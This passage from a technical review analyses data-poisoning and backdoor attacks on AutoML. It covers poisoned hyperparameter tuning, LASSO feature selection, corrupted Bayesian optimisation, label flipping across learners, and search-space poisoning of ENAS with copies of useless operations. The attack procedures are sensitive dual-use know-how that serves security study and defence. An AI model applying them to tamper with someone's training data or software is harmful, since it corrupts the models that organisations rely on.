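| No skip connections | 98.8% | 3.0 | 75.0% |
| Both changes | 84.2% | 4.6 | 65.6% |

Deepening the cell and replacing its skip connections together cut backdoor success by 15.7 points to 84%, which is still a serious threat. Replacing skip connections lowered success by only 1.1 points in the original cell and 6.2 in the deeper one. The replacement also adds filters, so its effect may come partly from the extra convolutions.

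The same changes increased the accuracy lost to label poisoning, especially the change to a deeper cell. Pang and colleagues suggest that a deeper network has more trouble fitting both the wrong labels and the correct ones. That is plausible, but it undercuts the original explanation that networks that train easily lose more accuracy because they fit the poison. By that explanation, networks that are harder to train should lose less, and these lost more. Fifty training passes may have been too few for the deeper networks, in which case longer training would reduce the accuracy they lose. So far, the results of the remedy support a link between trainability and vulnerability to backdoors, but not between trainability and vulnerability to random wrong labels.

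### Other explanations and later evidence

Skip connections don't easily explain the difference in vulnerability, because ResNet and DenseNet rely on them and both belong to the less vulnerable group. *BadRes* (2022) argues that these connections give a trigger a shortcut through the network, and describes an attack that exploits them and succeeds 97% of the time. This shows that an attacker can use skip connections, but it doesn't show that a network without them is safe. When *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* (2022) weakened the gradients through the skip connections of a ResNet-18 during training, the model learned the backdoor almost as well as before. Weakening the connections after training could reduce the attack's success faster than it reduced clean accuracy. The trained backdoor evidently made some use of the skip connections, but it could form without them.

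The backdoor gap may also exist simply because networks that learn the ordinary task better also learn the trigger better. *Checkerboard* (2026) found this tendency when it tested a clean-label backdoor on six networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Searched networks were 5.3 points more accurate than hand-designed ones on ImageNet32, so this could account for much of their vulnerability there. It is a poor explanation for the label-flipping gap on CIFAR-100, where the two groups had nearly the same clean accuracy.

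Recent theory complicates the argument about width. Pang and colleagues cite work showing that extremely wide networks train like linear models, as a reason why wide cells learn quickly. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, compare such "lazy" learners, whose internal features stay fixed, with learners that adapt their features to the data. For a small poisoned fraction $p$, the trigger strength $s$ that an attack needs grows as

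$$s_{\text{lazy}} \propto p^{-1/2}, \qquad s_{\text{feature}} \propto p^{-1/4}$$

An attacker with 100 times fewer poisoned examples needs a trigger 10 times stronger against a lazy learner, but only about 3.2 times stronger against one that learns features. If wide cells make a network lazier, they should also make it harder to backdoor. The exact result is for a single artificial neuron, though networks trained in the two regimes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 differed in the same direction. These results don't show how lazy real searched networks are, and wide cells may not be nearly wide enough for the effect to matter.

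Searched networks can also be more robust to wrong labels than hand-designed ones. Simon and colleagues added convolutions that inject noise to the DARTS search space and trained the resulting network on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. It reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a ResNet-18 trained with the standard loss. With half the labels wrong, the searched network reached 85.7% and the ResNet-18 57.8%. The searched network had about a ninth as many parameters, and the injected noise discourages memorising, so the result does not establish how ordinary DARTS would perform. It does show that using a search need not make a network more fragile, and that the available operations can matter more than whether a person or an algorithm arranged them.

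## Poisoning the choice of hyperparameters, features and learners

When a bank uses AutoML to predict loan defaults, the software chooses which features to keep, which learner to use and which hyperparameters to use, even if it doesn't search for a neural architecture. An attacker who can tamper with the data can influence all three choices. Some of these choices can also help the bank, because the same poison may do less harm under a different setting.

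### Tuning regularisation under attack

The setting that researchers have studied most closely is regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting individual training examples too closely. The common L2 version adds the squared weights to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{train}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\, \|w\|_2^2$$

The hyperparameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. L1 regularisation penalises the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero.

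Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, built an attack that optimises the poison $P$ and the victim's $\lambda$ together:

$$\min_{\lambda}\, \max_{P} \; \mathcal{L}_{val}\big(w^*(\lambda, P)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\lambda, P) \in \arg\min_w \mathcal{L}_{train}(D \cup P;\, w, \lambda)$$

The victim chooses $\lambda$ to lower the validation loss, and the attacker chooses $P$ to raise it. The victim measures this loss on a small trusted validation set, whose examples are known to be clean. The attacker can't alter that set but knows its contents, the training data and the learning algorithm, so the experiment is close to a worst case.

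The attack starts with copies of random training examples, gives them the wrong label, and puts them in place of clean examples. It then repeats three steps between 120 and 180 times:

1. Train the model from the start for a fixed number of steps.
2. Work backwards through those steps to calculate how the validation loss depends on $\lambda$ and on every feature of the poison.
3. Move the poison's features in the direction that raises the loss, and $\lambda$ in the direction that lowers it.

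Earlier attacks kept $\lambda$ at a constant value $\lambda_0$. A general inequality shows why this overstates the damage to a victim who retunes:

$$\max_P \min_\lambda \mathcal{L}_{val} \;\le\; \min_\lambda \max_P \mathcal{L}_{val} \;\le\; \max_P \mathcal{L}_{val}\big|_{\lambda = \lambda_0}$$

The left side is the loss of a victim who tunes $\lambda$ after the poison arrives, and the right side is the loss of one who never changes it. The inequality assumes that the attacker and the victim both find their best possible moves. Gradient methods may fail to find them, so a better attack could do more damage than the experiments show.

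A small loan table illustrates how a larger $\lambda$ helps. In 990 legitimate rows, every customer has a good payment record ($+1$) or a bad one ($-1$). Those with good records repaid ($+1$) and those with bad records defaulted ($-1$). The attacker adds ten rows with no payment record (0), a flag for a new occupation code (1) and the label "repaid". No legitimate training row has the flag. A linear model that minimises half the average squared error plus the L2 penalty learns the weights

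$$w_{\text{record}} = \frac{0.99}{0.99 + \lambda}, \qquad w_{\text{flag}} = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + \lambda}$$

Without a penalty, both weights equal 1, so a flagged customer with a bad record scores $-1 + 1 = 0$, on the boundary between default and repayment. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight on the record falls to 0.91 and the weight on the flag to 0.09, so the same customer scores $-0.82$, a clear prediction of default. The penalty shrinks the weight learned from the ten poisoned rows by 91%, but the weight learned from the 990 legitimate rows by only 9%.

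### What happened on images

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale images of clothing). They used logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and neural networks with two hidden layers.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classes** | 0 and 8 | Trousers and pullovers | Aeroplanes and frogs |
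| **Training images** | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| **Trusted validation images** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| **Test images** | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| **Largest number of poisoned images** | 1,750 (35%) | 1,750 (35%) | 1,750 (35%) |

The error curves for logistic regression, averaged over ten random splits of the data, followed the same pattern on all three datasets. With no regularisation, or with $\lambda$ tuned on clean data and then fixed, test error rose sharply as the amount of poison increased. A very large fixed $\lambda$ kept the rise moderate but made the model worse on clean data, especially on CIFAR-10. When the victim tuned $\lambda$ on the trusted set, accuracy on clean data was about as good as without regularisation, and error under heavy poisoning was about as low as with the very large $\lambda$.

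The tuned $\lambda$ rose with the amount of poison and then levelled off, so the penalty offset the poison only up to a point. In the neural networks, $\lambda$ rose faster in the later layers than in the first, which suggests that the attack acts mainly on the later layers. However, giving each layer its own $\lambda$ made almost no difference to test error.

In an earlier preprint, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to separate dogs from fish. With almost no regularisation, its error reached 12% when poison made up 16.6% of the training data. With $\lambda$ tuned on trusted data, the error rose moderately and stopped rising at about 10% poison.

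These results are good evidence for using trusted validation sets, but the experiments were limited. Every task had two classes, the networks were tiny by current standards, and the attacker wanted to raise the overall error. An attacker who wants one specific mistake may leave the validation loss almost unchanged, in which case tuning would not counter the attack.

### When the validation data are poisoned too

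The defence depends on validation rows that the attacker can't change. Returning to the loan table, suppose the software must choose between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ by validation loss. In a trusted set of recent customers, 2% have the flag, half of them with good records and half with bad, and their records predict repayment perfectly. The choice depends on which validation data the software uses:

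| Validation data | Loss with $\lambda = 0$ | Loss with $\lambda = 0.1$ | Setting chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, 2% of customers flagged | 0.0100 | 0.0043 | 0.1 |
| Same mixture as the poisoned training data | 0 | 0.0083 | 0 |
| Trusted, no flagged customers | 0 | 0.0042 | 0 |

A model that has learned the poison scores better on poisoned validation rows, so the software removes the penalty that would have protected it. In a trusted set of 500 customers, replacing seven unflagged rows with the attacker's rows is enough to reverse the choice. The last line of the table shows a different failure, in which the validation rows are all clean but none has the feature that the poison exploits. A trusted set therefore has to be representative as well as clean, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume.

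Ordinary cross-validation offers no such protection, because it uses every row for both training and validation. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues make this argument but did not run their attack against a victim who cross-validates on poisoned data, so their results don't show how much of the benefit would remain. This matters for AutoML because many frameworks choose settings by cross-validation on whatever table the user uploads. In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) advise organisations to readjust hyperparameters regularly when training data may be untrusted. Doing this with untrusted validation data could make matters worse.

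A larger trusted set isn't always better. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression with a tuned $\lambda$ had a lower test error when the trusted set was smaller, but on CIFAR-10 it had a lower error when the set was larger. The attacker in these experiments also uses the trusted set, and a larger one helps the attacker design poison that works on new images. An attacker who couldn't see the set wouldn't have this advantage, so the effect of the set's size may differ in practice.

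### Poisoning feature selection

Regularisation also selects features when it sets a column's weight to zero, because the model then ignores that column. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked three regularised linear methods used to select features: LASSO (L1 penalty), ridge regression (L2) and the elastic net (a mix of both). Ridge regression rarely sets a weight to exactly zero, so its users keep the columns with the largest weights.

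The task was to detect malicious PDF files by counting 114 keywords in each file. Xiao and colleagues trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000, and repeated the experiment with five pairs of training and test sets. The attacker adds files with fixed labels and adjusts their keyword counts, one file at a time, to raise the model's loss on clean data. After each adjustment the attacker refits the model, because the new file changes the weights. Xiao and colleagues capped the counts at 20 per keyword because otherwise one file with thousands of repetitions could have arbitrary influence.

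Adding 75 poisoned files, which made up 20% of the resulting training data, raised LASSO's error from 2% to 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Copying random files and flipping their labels did much less damage. An attacker who built the poison from a separate sample of files did about as well as one who knew the victim's training data.

The selected features changed much sooner than the error did. To compare the $k$ strongest features before and after the attack, Xiao and colleagues used Kuncheva's index,

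$$I = \frac{r\,d - k^2}{k\,(d - k)}$$

where $d$ is the total number of features and $r$ is the number that the two selections share. Two random selections of 30 keywords out of 114 share about eight on average, which gives an index near zero. Sharing 19 gives 0.5, and sharing all 30 gives 1. With less than 5% poison, LASSO's index was already close to zero, so its selection had little more in common with the original than a random one would.

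LASSO is fragile partly because it has a sharp threshold. For a model with one column $x$, a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and no constant term, LASSO keeps the column only if the average of $xy$ is further from zero than $\lambda$. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.10 and the average over 300 files is 0.11, so LASSO keeps the column. Six added files with $x = 1$ and $y = -1$ lower the average to

$$\frac{300 \times 0.11 - 6}{306} \approx 0.088$$

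and LASSO drops it. Each added file has a value in every column, so the same six files can push against many features at once. Ridge regression would only shrink the weight a little. Xiao and colleagues found it the most stable of the three methods and suggest that it spreads weight more evenly across features.

### Where the two studies disagree

Xiao and colleagues concluded that attackers can almost arbitrarily control feature selection, especially when the victim uses penalties that favour few features. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call that view of regularisation overly pessimistic. They agree that poison does severe damage when the victim tunes $\lambda$ on clean data and then keeps it, and they reproduced that effect on their own datasets. But they argue that the result doesn't extend to regularisation in general, because a victim who retunes on trusted data gets a stronger penalty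 and a smaller increase in error. They also found that L1 and L2 limited the error about equally well once the victim retuned, so the weakness of L1 in the earlier study may depend on keeping $\lambda$ fixed.

The disagreement is much more about prediction error than feature selection. In the later experiments, Kuncheva's index also fell as the amount of poison increased, even with a tuned $\lambda$. Tuning usually made the selected features more stable than no regularisation did, but less stable than a very large $\lambda$ did. A bank that retunes might therefore keep most of its accuracy but still get a misleading list of the factors that predict default, which matters if staff use the list to explain decisions.

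The later study doesn't show how the PDF detector would have performed. Xiao and colleagues trained on only 300 files, about 2.6 per keyword, whereas Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used 5,000 images and a different loss. Rerunning the PDF attack with $\lambda$ retuned on trusted files would test this directly.

### Searching with corrupted scores

The experiments above adjust $\lambda$ by gradient descent. AutoML tools often tune settings that have no gradient, such as the depth of a tree, and many use Bayesian optimisation for this. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores of the settings tried so far. For each untried setting $x$, the model gives an expected score $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. A standard rule called GP-UCB selects the setting with the highest value of $\mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x)$ to try next, which favours settings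 that look good or whose scores are still uncertain.

Researchers measure such a search by its regret, the total shortfall from the best setting $x^*$ over $T$ trials:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( f(x^*) - f(x_t) \big)$$

*Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) addresses searches in which an adversary also corrupts the scores. Suppose the changes add up to at most $C$ over all trials. One remedy is to make the search more cautious, and a short calculation shows how much. The expected score $\mu(x)$ is a weighted sum of past scores. The length of the vector of weights is at most $\sigma(x)/\sqrt{\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the noise variance that the model assumes. Corruption can therefore move $\mu(x)$ by no more than

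$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{\eta}}\; \sigma(x)$$

Adding $C/\sqrt{\eta}$ to $\beta$ makes the uncertainty range wide enough to cover the true score again. With that change, the usual analysis of GP-UCB gives

$$R_T = O\big( (\beta_T + C)\, \sqrt{T\, \gamma_T} \big)$$

where $\beta_T$ is the original multiplier and $\gamma_T$ is the most information that $T$ trials can provide about $f$. If $C$ is fixed and $\gamma_T$ grows slowly enough, the average regret per trial shrinks towards zero.

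This guarantee is useful against an attacker who tampers with a few reported results, for example in a shared log of past trials, but not against a poisoned validation set, which distorts the score of every trial. If each score can be off by $p$, then $C = pT$ and the bound grows faster than $T$. Total regret can't exceed $T$ when scores are between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative. The search would find the best setting for the poisoned validation data, and a more robust search rule can't fix that because it works only with the scores.

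A limit on the total size of the corruption may be unrealistic, even when only a few results are tampered with. Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions*, point out that methods that assume such a limit have no defence against a single large enough corruption. Their own method instead assumes a limit on the number of corrupted scores and allows each one to be arbitrarily wrong. One version keeps regret growing more slowly than the number of trials $T$ with up to about $T^{1/4}$ corruptions, and a version that adapts to the data does so with up to about $T^{1/7}$. Ignoring constants, these limits are about ten and four corrupted results in 10,000 trials. AutoML searches often run far fewer trials, and in 100 trials the limits are about three and two. Without corruption, the regret bounds match those of ordinary GP-UCB.

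The victim also has to guess how much corruption to prepare for. Overestimating $C$ is safe but slows the search. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) cites a 2022 result by He and colleagues on algorithms that don't know $C$. The result is for the related problem of linear bandits, in which scores depend linearly on $d$ features. If such an algorithm guarantees a regret of $R_T$ on clean data, corruption of about $R_T/d$ can force its regret to grow in proportion to $T$. With a typical guarantee of about $d\sqrt{T}$, an attacker needs a total corruption of only about $\sqrt{T}$. Extending this result to Gaussian processes would need a separate proof.

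### Choosing among learners

The choice of learner can matter more than any single setting. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three learners on 8,000 images from each of two datasets, treating every pixel as a column in a table. Random label flipping of 20% of the training data cost them the following accuracy, in percentage points:

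| Learner | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.05 | 5.00 |
| Linear support vector machine | 4.95 | 6.00 |
| Random forest | 0.75 | 0.20 |

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, so errors that affect only some trees tend to cancel out. Its losses here are so small that they could be due to chance, given a single random seed and 2,000 test images.

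In another comparison, the random forest was the least robust to flipped labels. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) trained ten learners to sort malware into seven families. The forest was among the most accurate on clean labels, but its accuracy fell almost in a straight line as they flipped up to 60% of the labels. The support vector machine lost almost no accuracy until more than 60% were wrong. A small neural network and one form of gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, were also robust, but two faster forms of boosting, XGBoost and LightGBM, were not.

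When 60% of labels are flipped at random among seven families, 40% of the examples in each family keep the correct label, and each of the six wrong labels appears on about 10%. A learner that averages over many similar examples can still find the right answer, while one that memorises single examples can't. How much a forest memorises depends on the data and on settings such as tree depth, so the two studies don't establish a fixed ranking of learners, and always choosing a forest doesn't make AutoML safe.

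An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do far more damage than one who flips them at random. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) attacks random forests trained on four tabular datasets. Its attack, Timber, tries flipping each label in turn, keeps the flip that lowers accuracy most, and repeats. Retraining every tree for every candidate flip would take too long, so Timber marks in advance which flips could change each branching point and regrows only the affected part of the tree. A faster version keeps the first flip it finds that lowers accuracy. The table shows F1, a score that combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives found), after flipping the labels of 10% of the training data.

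| Dataset | Clean | Timber | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Breast-Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Random flips did so little at these budgets that Calzavara and colleagues left them out of the comparison. They tuned the forests on clean data and kept the same settings after the attack, a practice that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues criticise. The forests were also small, with at most 15 trees, and had less random variation between trees than usual. A larger forest with settings retuned on trusted data might lose less, but nobody has tested this on these tables.

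### How poisoned validation scores affect the choice

None of these comparisons includes an automated choice between learners, but their figures can be used to estimate what poison could do to one. As with the candidates in an evolutionary search, randomly flipping validation labels shrinks the gap between two learners but usually leaves the better one ahead. Chosen flips are far more efficient. The attacker finds validation rows that the forest classifies correctly and logistic regression doesn't, and changes their labels to logistic regression's answers. Each change lowers the forest's count of correct answers by one and raises logistic regression's by one, so closing a gap of $g$ takes only $g/2$ of the rows. On clean MNIST, the forest led by 4.7 points, or 94 of 2,000 test images. If those images served as the validation set, changing 48 labels would put logistic regression ahead. The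 user would then have a learner that loses 7 points when training labels are flipped, whereas the forest loses less than one.

Poisoning can also do damage that doesn't show up in validation scores. Khan and Abusaqer planted a backdoor triggered by a small white square, and it worked on at least 96.7% of test images for every learner, dataset and budget. Accuracy on clean MNIST images never fell by more than 1.15 points. The random forest was the learner most resistant to flipped labels, but on MNIST the trigger worked on it every time. A tool that ranked learners by accuracy would have chosen the random forest, even with a clean validation set.

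### A defence for streaming AutoML

Some AutoML systems learn from a continuous stream of data, updating the model with every new row. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned such a system with data from IoTID20, a collection of network traffic from internet-connected devices. The software cleaned the data and selected features automatically. The researchers then tested five learners, all based on decision trees, under label flipping and random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range.

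Their defence was a form of adversarial training. For each batch of training data, they made extra examples with the same kind of attack and trained on both. The table gives each learner's accuracy with none, 40% or all of the training labels flipped.

| Learner | Undefended: 0% | 40% | 100% | Defended: 0% | 40% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
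| Leveraging Bagging | 0.898 | 0.191 | 0.058 | 0.429 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| Streaming Random Patches | 0.936 | 0.286 | 0.055 | 0.112 | 0.153 | 0.906 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.058 | 0.942 | 0.058 | 0.703 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 0.942 | 0.839 | 0.058 | 0.123 | 0.076 | 0.058 |

The repeated accuracy of 0.942 suggests that some of the models always predict the more common class. If that class makes up a share $m$ of the test data, such a model has an accuracy of $m$. Its precision is $m$ on the common class and zero on the other, so its average precision weighted by class size is $m^2$, and its weighted F1 score is $2m^2/(1+m)$. With $m = 0.942$, these formulas give a precision of 0.887 and an F1 score of 0.914, which match the published 0.888 and 0.914 after allowing for rounding. Three of the five undefended learners have exactly these published scores on clean data,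 so they had apparently learned only which class is more common. The two Hoeffding trees look immune to 40% flipping because even on clean data they did no better than always predicting the common class.

The best defended result under total label flipping, for Streaming Random Patches, has the same problem. Its F1 score of 0.904 is lower than the 0.914 that a model gets by always predicting the common class. Its accuracy and precision imply that it found only about 15% of the rare class. On clean data the same defended learner had an accuracy of 11.2%, so the detector would have been useless to a user who installed the defence and was never attacked.

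The design of the defence probably explains this. The scores are consistent with a two-class problem, where flipping a label always gives the other one. When the stream is clean, the defence adds a wrongly labelled example for each correct one, and the labels cancel out. When the attacker has flipped every label, flipping again restores the correct one. If the added examples come last in each batch, a learner that gives more weight to recent data would do badly on the clean stream and well on the fully poisoned one, as Streaming Random Patches did. Adaptive Random Forest did badly on both, so this can't be the whole explanation.

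Comparing the two versions of the defence supports the idea that the flipped examples cause the damage. With no attack, defended Adaptive Random Forest had an accuracy of 0.123 when the added examples had flipped labels and 0.946 when they had noisy features. For Streaming Random Patches, the accuracies were 0.112 and 0.923. Only the Hoeffding Adaptive Tree did better with flipped labels, and its accuracy with them was the same as that of always predicting the same class.

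Some of the measured damage is still too large to dismiss. Flipping 40% of the labels cut the accuracy of undefended Leveraging Bagging by 71 points and that of Streaming Random Patches by 65, while two sets of runs without poison differed by at most 0.6 points for any undefended learner. At that rate of flipping, four of the five learners were less accurate with the defence than without it, which is evidence against using this defence for label flipping.

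Noise did much less harm, and the evidence that the defence helps against it is weak. At 40% noise, the defence raised the F1 score of Leveraging Bagging from 0.709 to 0.921. But with noise in all of the training data, the undefended version scored 0.937 and the defended one 0.933, so the 0.709 may have come from an unlucky run. Nwokoye and colleagues leave repeated runs and significance tests to future work. They also compare the five learners separately and don't report which one the software would have chosen, so they don't measure how poisoning affects automated selection.

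They also tested whether drift detectors, which raise an alarm when a model's errors change over time, would respond to the poison. The most sensitive detector raised 13 alarms for the undefended Hoeffding Tree on clean data and 13 with 40% of the labels flipped. In the run with the most alarms, one of the 24 coincided with a poisoned example. Under label flipping, no alarms coincided with poisoned examples, even when every training label was wrong. If the alarms referred to training rows, all of them should have coincided with poison in that case, so the overlap count does not reliably measure whether the detector responds to an attack.

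## Corrupting the list of operations a search may use

The attacks described so far all work through the data. An attacker who can edit the search software, for instance through a shared code library, can instead add useless operations to the search space. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's images, labels or task, and cleaning the data doesn't stop the attack.

Attackers sometimes compromise shared libraries. OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports malicious code in released versions of a library for training neural networks. But an attacker with that much access could also steal data or tamper with the finished model, so poisoning the search space is worthwhile only if it does real harm and the victim doesn't notice.

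### How ENAS picks operations

Wu, Saxena and Jain tested the idea on Efficient Neural Architecture Search (ENAS) in *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search*. ENAS, which Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, combines reinforcement learning with shared weights.

The controller builds a 12-layer network one layer at a time. At each layer, it chooses an operation and which earlier layers to connect. The list of six operations has four convolutions and two kinds of pooling. The controller gives each operation a score, turns the scores into probabilities with the same softmax formula as DARTS, and draws one operation at random according to those probabilities.

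Training alternates between two phases. In the first, ENAS draws a new network for each batch of training images and updates the shared weights that the network uses. In the second, it freezes the weights and updates the controller, using the accuracy of drawn networks on small batches of validation images as the reward. After training, Pham and colleagues draw several networks, keep the one with the best score and retrain it from scratch. On CIFAR-10, this network had a test error of 4.23%, compared with 5.86% for a randomly drawn network trained the same way.

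### Why useless operations survive

The reward goes to a whole network, so a useless operation gets credit whenever it appears alongside good ones. Adam and Lorraine (2019) describe this problem in *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques*, along with a feedback loop in which frequently drawn operations get more training, which raises their scores and makes the controller draw them more. They also found that the controller's choices hardly depended on its earlier choices for the same network. Their experiments were on language models, so the findings may not carry over fully to image networks.

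ENAS can still tolerate one bad operation. *QENAS*, a later course project by Wu and Jain, added to the list a single dropout layer that sets every value to zero. The test error was 24.87%, about the same as the 25.33% published for the clean list.

Adding duplicates makes the bad operation much harder to avoid. Each copy is a separate entry with its own score, so the controller has to learn to reject every copy individually. ENAS also limits how firmly it can reject them. To stop the controller from settling on a choice too early, it keeps every score between $-c$ and $c$, and $c$ was 1.5 in these experiments. An original operation can therefore be at most $e^{3} \approx 20$ times as likely as a bad copy. With $k$ bad copies and six originals, the share of bad choices can't fall below

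$$\frac{k}{k + 6e^{2c}}$$

| Bad copies added | Share of bad choices before training | Lowest possible share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 1% |
| 6 | 50% | 5% |
| 36 | 86% | 23% |
| 120 | 95% | 50% |
| 300 | 98% | 71% |

With 300 copies, even a perfectly trained controller would fill more than eight of the 12 layers with bad operations on average. Wu, Saxena and Jain attribute the damage to weight sharing, but this limit on the controller could account for much of it.

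Duplicates also leave the good operations undertrained. One pass over the 45,000 training images takes about 352 batches. If all choices are equally likely, each original operation in a given layer gets about 59 updates per pass with the clean list, but only about one update after 300 copies are added.

### Error rates by type and number

*Towards One Shot Search Space Poisoning in Neural Architecture Search* (Saxena, Wu and Jain, 2021) repeated the attack with a wider range of operations. The identity operation passes its input on unchanged. Gaussian noise adds large random numbers, and a transposed convolution roughly reverses the change in size that an ordinary convolution makes. The table gives test error on CIFAR-10 in per cent, averaged over three runs.

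| Operation added | 6 copies | 36 copies | 120 copies | 300 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 30.93 | 41.31 | 52.38 | 67.97 |
| Gaussian noise | 46.73 | 73.82 | 84.44 | 85.49 |
| Dropout of all values | 37.60 | 51.88 | 71.16 | 84.31 |
| Transposed convolutions | 22.43 | 37.15 | 63.89 | 64.14 |
| Mixture of all these | 33.73 | 56.02 | 79.03 | 70.14 |

The trend is clear, but small differences in error mean little. Saxena and colleagues report the clean test error as 25.33% in one table and 19.8% in another, and the mixture apparently did less harm with 300 copies than with 120. Dropout can do harm without erasing every value. In the earlier experiments, 300 dropout layers that each erased 90% of the values gave an error of 82.07%.

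Saxena and colleagues call adding 300 operations to a list of six "unreasonable", so they looked for a smaller attack. They added just two operations, dropout of all values and a convolution with filter points 50 pixels apart, and test error rose to 90.00%.

That is chance level for ten classes. An error rate of exactly 90% suggests that the network gave every image the same label, because CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 images of each class. Wu and Jain explain that the attack filled the shared weights with "not a number" values, the result of invalid calculations. Since all candidates share some weights, such as those in the final classification layer, one failed update can break every network in the search. The controller then gets the same chance-level reward whatever it chooses, so it can't learn which choices are better.

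The two-operation result may also be hard to reproduce. Saxena and colleagues tested six additions that, judging by the set's label, included the same two operations. The test error from that search was only 31.79%, but the search should have collapsed too if the pair reliably corrupts the shared weights.

### A bad architecture or bad weights?

None of these error rates isolates the harm to the architecture. Pham and colleagues retrained the chosen network from scratch, but neither poisoning study reports doing so. Both studies appear to have measured networks running on shared weights, since their clean baselines had errors of 20% to 25%, several times the 5.86% of Pham and colleagues' retrained random network.

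Retraining would remove invalid values left in the shared weights and let undertrained convolutions train fully. It wouldn't help a network made up mostly of identity operations, which has few filters to train, or one that still contains layers that erase their input. The attack probably produces worse architectures when the list contains hundreds of bad copies, but the published figures can't show how much worse.

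### Would the user notice?

A user who checks the final accuracy would notice the strongest attacks at once. An error of 90% on a ten-class problem looks like a software fault, and training a hand-designed network on the same data would rule out the data as the cause. The attack would mainly have wasted computing time. Each of Saxena and colleagues' experiments took 18 to 36 hours.

The weakest attacks would go unnoticed because they have almost no effect. Adding two transposed convolutions gave a test error of 24.25%, slightly below that of the clean search. Attacks of intermediate strength are more worrying. Adding six copies of the identity operation raised the error from about 25% to 31%, which someone working on an unfamiliar dataset might accept as the best available, although a comparison with a standard network could reveal the problem.

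Anyone who reads the list of operations would spot the attacks even more easily. Three hundred copies next to six originals are obvious. The two-operation attack is shorter, but a dropout rate of 100% makes no sense in any network. The stretched convolution is also odd, because eight of its nine filter points always fall outside CIFAR-10's 32-pixel-wide images.

But users rarely read a library's default settings, so an automatic check would be more dependable. A short script could remove duplicates and run each operation twice on the same images, flagging any that return invalid values, only zeros, or very different results each time. This would catch the dropout and noise layers but miss a single identity operation, which is legitimate in some search spaces. The script should be kept separate from the library, since an attacker who can edit the list could otherwise edit the check too.

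### Is weight sharing to blame?

DARTS also shares weights, and it can fail with only one bad operation per edge. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) gave it a choice between a convolution and an operation that replaces its input with random noise. DARTS chose noise for five of the eight operations in its normal cell. Zela and colleagues retrained the chosen networks from scratch, so the test error measures harm to the architecture. It was 7.20% on CIFAR-10, more than twice what DARTS achieves in its usual search space.

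Random search with shared weights did even worse, with an error of 8.07%. Because it has no controller or architecture parameters, this result suggests that scores based on shared weights can be misleading on their own. Stronger regularisation during the search cut DARTS's error to 3.56%.

The rule for choosing operations also affects the error. DARTS keeps the operation with the largest architecture parameter. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, trained the same kind of supernet but removed each operation in turn and kept the one whose removal lowered validation accuracy most. With the noise operation on the list, this change reduced error from 7.20% to 2.64%. The shared weights evidently contained enough information to tell a convolution from noise, but the usual rule did not use it. On CIFAR-100, error fell by a smaller proportion,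 from 22.85% to 20.80%.

The weakness therefore isn't unique to ENAS, but weight sharing doesn't make it inevitable. The problem with duplicates may be more specific to ENAS, because their probabilities add up each time the controller draws an operation. DARTS compares individual operations when it makes its final choice, so the scores of 300 copies would not add up. The copies would still dilute the convolution's contribution during the search, but neither Zela and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested that case.

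Wu and Jain tried to fix ENAS by replacing its controller. They first hoped to defend against the two-operation attack, and tried resetting the shared weights whenever those weights became invalid. They then moved to the easier test with one added dropout layer. Their new controllers used a table that recorded, for each pair of operations, the best or worst reward earned by any network containing both.

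| Controller | Test error with one dropout layer added |
|---|---|
| Original ENAS | 24.87% |
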